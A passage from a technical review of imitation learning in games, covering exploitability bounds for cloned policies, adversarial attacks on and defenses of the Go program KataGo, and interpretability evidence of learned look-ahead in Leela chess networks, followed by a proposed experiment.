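The regret of σ is the most that any player could gain by ignoring the advice while the others follow it:

regret(σ) = max [J(σ, with one player deviating) − J(σ)]

The regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. In the gambit game, the network that always plays B has a value gap of zero, because it draws with a perfect opponent, as the expert does. Its regret gap is half a point, because the opponent can turn the draw into a win.

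Tang and colleagues prove that a learner can visit the same states as the expert equally often and take the same actions there, yet still have a regret gap as large as the game allows. In their example, the gap grows in proportion to the length of the game because a player who deviates can reach a state where the learner has never seen what the expert would do.

If the expert's play reaches every state with probability at least β, cloning's regret gap is guaranteed to be at most proportional to εuT/β, where ε is the cloning error, u is recoverability and T is the length of the game. In chess, β is effectively zero, because almost no legal positions occur in expert games. The factor of 1/β remains even if the learner can practice in the game, as long as it is still judged only by how closely its behavior matches the demonstrations.

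Their algorithm BLADES does remove it, by extending DAgger to deviating players. It plays out every possible deviation and queries the expert in the resulting positions. It is a theoretical device, since the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states.

### How far an opponent can move play from the data

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, replace β with a less demanding measure. They study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with training data from two experts who each play a best reply to the other. For one side, their coefficient is

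C = max over s of d(s; expert, best reply) / d(s; expert, expert opponent)

Here d(s; x, y) is how often position s arises when x plays the network's side and y plays the opponent's. The "best reply" is the opponent who does best against the network. The expert plays the network's side in both cases, so C isolates the effect of the opponent's choices. The full coefficient adds the same ratio for the other side.

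If the gambit appears in one expert game in a thousand and the best opponent plays it every time, C is 1,000. If the gambit never appears in expert games, C is infinite. Spencer and colleagues' coverage number is similar, but it measures how far the learner's own play moves from the data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the combined exploitability of the two cloned policies is at most

8 C T² √(S A log²(2S/δ) / N)

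where S is the number of positions, A is the largest number of moves available to either player, N is the number of expert games, and T stands for the game's effective length. If C is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many games. Chess has so many positions that the bound is useless as a number, but it does show how the required data grow with the opponent's power to leave the expert's positions.

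Freihaut and colleagues also prove that some such coefficient is unavoidable. For any method that learns only from a fixed set of expert games, there is a game with infinite C in which the learner remains highly exploitable, even if it has unlimited data and knows exactly how moves change the position.

That result covers only deviations that would leave the opponent no worse off against the expert, which excludes the gambit because it loses to a perfect player. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows that such bad moves matter too. In its three-state example, which closely resembles the gambit game, one player can enter a state that expert play never reaches, so the learner can't know the right strategy there.

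The relevant coefficient is therefore C_max, the largest value of C over all policies the learner might end up with. Any method without access to the expert needs a number of games at least proportional to C_max/ε² to bring exploitability down to ε. Cloning needs a number at most proportional to C_max²/ε². A better method of learning from the same games could reduce the dependence on C_max but not remove it.

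Asking the expert questions removes this problem. The earlier paper's algorithm, MURMAIL, trains an opponent to reach positions where the learner and the expert disagree most, then asks the expert what to do there. The number of questions grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes 256 times as many questions. The later paper's algorithm first practices reaching each position against the expert, and needs only four times as many questions to halve the error.

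These impossibility results assume that the learner isn't told who wins. A chess program can detect checkmate, so it could refute a gambit by search, but a network that only imitates moves can't.

### When unseen positions resemble seen ones

The results so far treat every position as unrelated to every other, which is too pessimistic for a neural network. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, analyze games in which a list of features φ describes each position and move, and in which rewards and the chances of reaching each next position are linear in those features. Their coefficient is the largest value of

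√(φ̄ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ̄)

where φ̄ is the average feature list when an opponent deviates, and Λ is the average of φφᵀ over the expert's data. The value is large when a deviation produces combinations of features that the data barely cover. It can be small even for positions that never appeared, provided their features are familiar. This may be why the network that Mészáros and colleagues tested handled puzzles with an extra queen so well.

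Good features are hard to find. In a race between two players on a three-by-three grid, researchers trained a cloned policy on hand-designed features that described where the players stood relative to each other and the goal. The policy fitted its training data perfectly but remained exploitable. When a small network learned the features instead, the policy's exploitability fell to zero.

Viano and colleagues also tested cloning in Connect Four, where the first player can force a win. They compared a network that cloned a perfect solver with one trained interactively. In the interactive training, an exploring opponent reached new positions and the solver supplied the right moves. Both networks played first. One of their opponents tried to move the game outside the training data. While it was losing, it chose at random among inferior moves that didn't lose at once, and after the network made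 a mistake, it switched to perfect play. The other opponents were versions of the solver with different amounts of randomness.

| Opponent | Games won by the clone | Games won by the interactively trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to leave the data | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, least random | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, moderately random | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, most random | 54% | 97% |

The clone also won no games against the least random solver, so its 0% in the first row doesn't show that deliberate steering did extra harm. The last row is more informative because the clone, a copy of a perfect player, beat the most random opponent only about half the time, even though that opponent spread its moves almost evenly over the seven columns.

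### Why a low training error doesn't bound exploitability

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that for games in general, a network's imitation error puts no limit on how much an opponent can exploit it. If the expert's play covers every position, a network with zero error can't be exploited, but even a tiny error breaks this guarantee. They construct games in which the critical position is so rare in expert play that a network can always go wrong there and still have an error below any chosen threshold. The best opponent steers the game straight to that position.

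Even when the whole game is known, just computing the lowest exploitability compatible with a given error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, for which no fast method is known.

Exploitability has a useful bound if the expert's policy is the best choice whatever the other players do. With n players and a cloning error of ε, exploitability is then at most 2nεT². Chess doesn't meet this condition, because a risky trap can score better against a weak opponent than the move a perfect player would choose.

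Bergerault and colleagues also give a weaker condition, that small errors by the network change the opponent's best reply only slightly. If δ(ε) is the largest such change, the bound becomes (2nε + δ(ε))T². The gambit game fails this condition as badly as possible, because the opponent's best reply switches completely from solid play to the gambit even though the network makes no errors on the expert's positions.

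### An attack on KataGo

Self-play programs aren't limited to an expert's games, and they also learn from who won. In theory, idealized versions of self-play converge to a policy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how far this holds for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

The adversary was a second network trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, but it played every training game against KataGo rather than itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could query that network but not inspect its weights. Training started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones with more search.

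The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that blocked early passes and trained another adversary.

The new adversary found a more serious flaw. In Go, players capture a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

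The table shows results against KataGo without the rule on passing. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helps, but it is an impractical defense. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million visits a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

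The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Like the gambit, its strategy fails against anyone who knows how to respond but beats a much stronger program that doesn't. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same researcher also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

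Other programs have the same weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players have used the strategy to beat several more.

### Three attempts at a defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

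Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from this program and two other defenses. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the second, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups.

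| Defense | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Newly trained attacker, ring | 512 | 81% |
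| Same network | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds gave the best protection. With modest search, the final network beat all the earlier attackers in the series most of the time, and the newly trained attacker had little success at 4,096 visits. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at a very high search budget. Training it took about a quarter of the computation spent on the defended network, while training the new attacker took less than 5%.

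The attack without a ring, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, shows that the problem isn't limited to one shape. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking one back. KataGo trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

The latest published test of KataGo against newly trained attackers appears to be the one on the May 2024 network. There seems to be no published evidence from 2025 or 2026 that the weakness has gone away.

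### Whether self-play is to blame

The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that always faces an equally strong opponent with the same habits may never explore such positions. But all the programs they tested learned by self-play, so the cause could also be something more general about deep learning. A fair comparison would require an equally strong program trained in some other way.

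Adding ring positions to the training data stopped only the attacks that resembled them, so a lack of such positions can't be the whole explanation. The attacks differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and humans find them all about equally easy to defend against. The networks seem to have learned particular versions of the attack instead of the general principle.

The labels may be part of the problem, because KataGo's training moves come from its own search, which relies on the same network that misjudges rings. BLADES and MURMAIL instead assume an expert who knows the right move in the new positions. Nine rounds of training also cover only the attacks that nine attackers found, whereas BLADES considers every possible deviation. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, faster ways of finding attacks or training methods that build up a varied population of opponents.

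### Rare positions and determined opponents

These positions are so rare in normal play that the flaw probably hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to analyze ordinary games or wants to know how it would score against typical opponents. KataGo has been available since 2019 and many professionals use it, yet Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case in which anyone exploited the flaw.

The network fails against an opponent who knows about the flaw, because that opponent decides how often the positions that expose it come up. If a ring arises in one normal game in a million and the attacker can force one in every game, the coefficient C is a million. The rarity of these positions in normal games also makes the flaw harder to remove, because ordinary self-play provides almost no examples to learn from.

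A chess network's rating from ordinary games measures its performance against opponents who aren't looking for a particular weakness. It is weak evidence of how well the network would do against someone who can play thousands of practice games against a copy and reuse whatever works.

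## Whether on-policy training produces internal look-ahead

Internal look-ahead means that a network computes where its moves lead in a single forward pass, without search. A network that does this should play unfamiliar positions better than one that only recognizes patterns, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. If networks could learn look-ahead only from on-policy data, self-play would have an advantage that no collection of expert games could match.

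### Why a network's own mistakes might teach it to calculate

The argument for this has four steps:

1. In familiar positions, a network can usually match the expert by recognizing patterns, such as recapturing a piece that the opponent has just taken.
2. Sometimes a pattern suggests a bad move, and the game then reaches positions where the patterns are less reliable.
3. On-policy training puts those positions in the data with the right moves attached, so relying on the patterns now raises the loss.
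4. Fixing one pattern leads to other mistakes and other positions. Computing the consequences of a move works in all of them, so training eventually favors it.

The last step is the weakest, because a network can also lower its loss by learning a narrower pattern. After losing a bishop on h3, it might learn not to capture there when the g-pawn can advance and trap the bishop. KataGo seems to have done something like this with the ring attack, learning to stop some versions but not others.

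Another weakness of the argument is that a network can't fit expert data perfectly with simple patterns either. Human games, especially those between amateurs, contain many positions where the obvious move fails.

### Labels that come from a search

A rival explanation is that look-ahead comes from the labels, the moves the network is trained to imitate. When an engine picks these moves, its choice depends on what would happen several moves later, so two nearly identical boards can have very different labels. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which White's best move is a rook sacrifice that forces mate in three. With an extra white bishop on c3, the best move is a queen move that mates immediately. To get both boards right, a network must respond to whatever makes the difference, regardless of whose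 play led to them.

The two explanations predict different results for a network trained on human positions with Stockfish's labels. If look-ahead comes from the labels, this network should look ahead about as well as one trained on its own positions with the same labels. If look-ahead requires a network to learn from its own mistakes, the network trained on human positions should look ahead less.

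Human moves also reflect some search, since people calculate before they move. But McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding tree search to Maia made it worse at predicting human moves. Imitating humans may therefore reward calculation less than imitating an engine does.

### Future moves inside Leela

Most of the evidence on look-ahead in chess comes from one Leela network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without its search. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares and moves information between squares through components called attention heads.

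The test used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker Leela network didn't. Each has a single winning line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves, so the third move is the solving player's second.

One test was activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board with a different best move, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this made the puzzle's best move less likely, the network needed the information stored on that square.

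Patching layer 10 at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, patching the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

The second test was ablation, which sets part of the network's computation to zero. One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Removing that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

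A probe trained on the network's activations predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Patching and ablation show that the network uses this information, since the probe shows only that the activations contain it.

The selected puzzles were atypical. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the puzzles before selection. The effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

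*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit. Cruz also used 609 puzzles in which the network had no clear preference between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often made the network favor the other line, as one would expect if it takes both lines into account.

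However, the size of the effects depended heavily on the geometry of the line. For example, the head that Jenner and colleagues identified had the largest effect when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move landed on a different square. Cruz concedes that the tests can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

These studies show that a network can learn to look ahead, but they don't show that training on its own mistakes caused this. Jenner and colleagues explain in an appendix that Leela was trained by supervised learning on searches run by an earlier model. Those searches also chose the moves in the training games, so the data probably contained few of the positions that the on-policy argument relies on. This fits the rival explanation better, but the evidence from Leela can't distinguish the two explanations because its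 training positions and labels both came from search.

### Solutions that the final layer discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which moves the same Leela network would play if it stopped partway through its computation. They used a technique called the logit lens, which passes the activations after each layer to the network's output stage as if the remaining layers had contributed nothing. This gives a ranking of moves at every layer. Choosing moves this way gave a rating of 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

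The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. In some of the roughly 1,140 puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had found the solution and a later layer replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and their figures imply that there were about 450.

They then collected a larger set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues except that the full network had to get the first move wrong. It also had to be able to continue the winning line from the correct first move, giving each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier ones had been played.

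In 87% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. In 97%, it estimated a higher win probability after the right move than after the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on this set of puzzles, which the network got wrong, and found much the same pattern. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single connection that Jenner and colleagues identified again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore still operating in these positions.

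In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first just before its last processing step. To find out why the network then dropped it, the researchers measured which features of a position each layer favored, using terms from the hand-written evaluation in an old version of Stockfish. Early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

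To test whether this preference for safe play caused the failures, they steered the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations, much as Karvonen did with the skill vector. They calculated the vector from ordinary game positions and chose its strength on the general puzzle set. Reducing the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats just before the final layer raised the solve rate on general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside the general set. Vectors in random directions helped much less.

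This is good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the failures, but weaker evidence that steering simply lets the network play solutions it had already found by look-ahead. On the general set, the steered network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and these account for nearly half of the 519 puzzles gained. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them even if it calculates no better. With the same setting, the network failed 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

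In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a single case of a similar failure in a newer Leela network. The network gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that mates at once and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced the mating move's low probability to features that put too much weight on defense.

### What the search would have taught

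Leela's network learns to match a search, so it might have been right to reject these moves if the search would have rejected them too. Sandmann and colleagues checked by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training data. The search's move probabilities, which would have been the training target, gave the right move 93.1% on average and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network gave it a median probability of 16%.

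The training target would therefore have corrected the network if these positions had come up in training. Sandmann and colleagues think they most likely never did. This is trivially true of the exact positions, but the explanation depends on whether positions of this kind were rare, and the researchers didn't count them. They probably were rare, because Lichess puzzles often begin after a kind of blunder that programs with search seldom make.

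Rarity may not be the only cause. On puzzles that the full network solves, the second-to-last layer ranks the right first move highest only 77% of the time, so the final layer usually helps. A network of limited size might keep a useful preference for safety even after training on many exceptions.

These results count against the claim that self-play guarantees robust look-ahead. The look-ahead that Leela's network has learned still works in these positions, but it doesn't reliably determine the network's move. A tendency that suits the training positions carries over to positions where it is wrong, as happens with move imitation under covariate shift. Search didn't prevent this, and may have contributed by keeping the relevant positions out of the training games.

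The rival explanation doesn't guarantee robust play either, because the search would have labeled only the positions that came up in training, though it would have labeled almost all of them correctly.

The full program makes up for most of this forgetting by searching, which a network playing alone cannot do. The engine finds the right first move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles when it searches 8 positions and in 98% when it searches 800.

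### Self-play without search

A supporter of the on-policy argument could reply that Leela never had on-policy training, because search chose the moves in its training games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) come close to testing this in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They further trained a newer Leela network on games it played against itself without search. The network learned from its own estimates of whether each move had improved its chances.

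The best version was trained with a penalty for dropping moves that the original network rated as promising. In about two thousand training steps, the share of puzzles solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the share of mates in four solved rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

Without any such penalty, the network became better at short mates and much worse at long ones. For mates in five, the geometric mean of its probability of playing the whole solution fell to 7% of the original level, though a few near-zero probabilities can pull a geometric mean down sharply. Its games also converged on a single line of play. Practice on its own positions therefore didn't lead this network to calculate more deeply.

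Even the successful version seems to have reordered moves the network already favored. The newly solved puzzles were mostly near misses, and none were puzzles where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%. The training was short and started from a network that was already very strong, so longer training from scratch could turn out differently. Miłosz and colleagues measured only the moves, so we can't tell from their results whether look-ahead inside the network changed.

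### Planning in Sokoban

The best evidence for the on-policy side comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found planning inside an agent trained to play it, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) describe the planning mechanism in a Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. According to Sandmann and colleagues' summary of these studies, the planning affects what the agents do.

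Model-free agents can learn to plan from rewards in their own games, so a network does not need training moves labelled by search to learn to plan.

This doesn't show that the agents had to learn from their own positions to plan. Sokoban is hard to solve without thinking ahead, so a network that copied an expert solver on the same levels might also learn to plan. Finding out would require comparing the agents with such a network.

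### Networks trained by imitation

No published study appears to have tested the Maia or ChessBench networks for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that ChessBench's largest network may have learned it, since its design and strength are similar to Leela's, but they didn't check. Lomasov and colleagues searched that network for chess concepts but not for future moves.

The closest test is by Razlighi and colleagues, who trained a general image-editing network to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. It trained on a million Lichess puzzles, using only the first move of each solution. It never trained on positions from its own play.

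They then trained probes to find the squares involved in the opponent's reply and in the player's next move. They left out squares that earlier moves had used, so that a probe couldn't succeed by finding the mark for the first move. For the reply, the probe's average precision, a measure of how highly it ranks the right squares, was 47.8%, compared with 40.9% for a probe that received the board and the correct first move but not the network's activations. For the player's next move, the figures were 47.1% and 41.4%.

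So a network can pick up some information about future moves by imitation alone. But the effect is modest, and there were no patching or ablation experiments to check whether the network relies on this information. The training positions were all puzzles, which demand more calculation than ordinary positions.

The same paper has the clearest evidence that labels matter, because it varies them while holding the positions fixed. The researchers trained two copies of a video network on the same million puzzles, for the same number of steps. One learned to draw only the first move and the other to draw the whole winning line. The copy trained on only the first move got that move right in 33.7% of test puzzles, while the copy trained on the whole line got it right in 41.7%.

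A simpler experiment used mazes with two corridors that were identical except for a wall partway along one of them. A network trained on only the first step chose correctly when the wall was one or two cells away, but did no better than chance when it was five or more cells away. A network trained to draw the next eight steps chose correctly 92% of the time even when the wall was twelve cells away. With eight times as much training, the network trained on only the first step solved every test maze. Training on eight steps therefore made look-ahead quicker to learn, but wasn't essential.

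A network that represents the future can still predict it wrongly. When the video network chose a bad first move, it tended to depict the opponent replying weakly, which made the move seem to work. On average, the depicted reply left the player's win probability 36 percentage points higher than the best reply would have, compared with four points higher after a good first move.

| Network | Whose play produced the positions | Source of the training signal | Evidence of look-ahead |
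|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | An earlier network with search | The same search | Patching, ablation and probes |
| Sokoban agents | The agents themselves | Rewards | Planning that affects the agents' actions |
| Razlighi and colleagues' image network | Humans | Puzzle solutions checked by an engine | Probes only |
| ChessBench networks | Humans | Stockfish | Not tested |
| Maia | Humans | The same humans | Not tested |

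The missing tests would be fairly easy to run on Maia-3. Monroe and colleagues gave it the same kind of design as Leela's newer networks, with separate activations for each square and an output that scores moves by their starting and landing squares. Jenner and colleagues' methods rely on these features. If the tests showed that Maia-3 or a ChessBench network uses future moves, on-policy data could not be necessary for look-ahead. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the network might be too small or the labels too noisy.

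### An experiment that could decide

To isolate the effect of the positions, researchers would train two networks of the same design for the same length of time, on the same number of positions, with labels from the same engine. One would learn from positions in human games, and the other from positions that a network of the same kind reached when playing without search.

Researchers could build the second set with a few rounds of DAgger, starting from a network trained on human positions and using Stockfish as the expert. After several rounds, the positions should resemble those the final network reaches by itself. The games would need varied openings and some randomness.

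The experiment would take a manageable amount of computation. Stockfish could label 40 million new positions, as many labels as Ruoss and colleagues gave each of their small networks, in about 11 days on 64 processors. ChessBench already supplies the human positions. Networks that small may not learn to look ahead, so the researchers would first have to find a size at which at least one network does.

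They would then measure two things:

- **Look-ahead.** Patching, ablation and probes, all on the same puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that their network solved, but two networks will solve different ones, so the main comparison should use puzzles that both solve. The logit lens would show how often each network finds a solution and then discards it.
- **Play in unfamiliar positions.** The average win probability lost per move in Chess960, in positions with extra queens, and in positions that follow a blunder but are still worth playing. Both networks should play from the same positions, including some that neither kind of training game would produce.

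| Look-ahead | Play in unfamiliar positions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger with the network's own positions | Better with its own positions | Own mistakes teach the network to calculate |
| About equal | About equal | The labels matter more than who reached the positions |
| About equal | Better with its own positions | Own positions add useful patterns, or teach the network to act on what it calculates |
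| Stronger with the network's own positions | About equal | The network calculates more but overrides the result, as Leela does |

If training on the network's own positions did produce more look-ahead, the reason might be that those positions were harder. Researchers could test this by training a third network on equally difficult positions from human games, measuring difficulty by how deep Stockfish has to search to find the best move. If that network looked ahead just as well, difficulty would be the cause, and researchers could find suitable positions without having the network play.

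The researchers should also test the networks at several points during training, because the maze network caught up after eight times as many steps. Otherwise they might mistake a difference in how fast the networks learn for a difference in what they can learn.

To test the rival explanation directly, researchers could train another pair of networks on the same two sets of positions, but with labels from an engine that looks only one move ahead. If look-ahead nearly vanished in both networks, that would mean it depends on labels that reflect deeper search. If it remained only in the network trained on its own positions, the on-policy argument would have its first direct support in chess.
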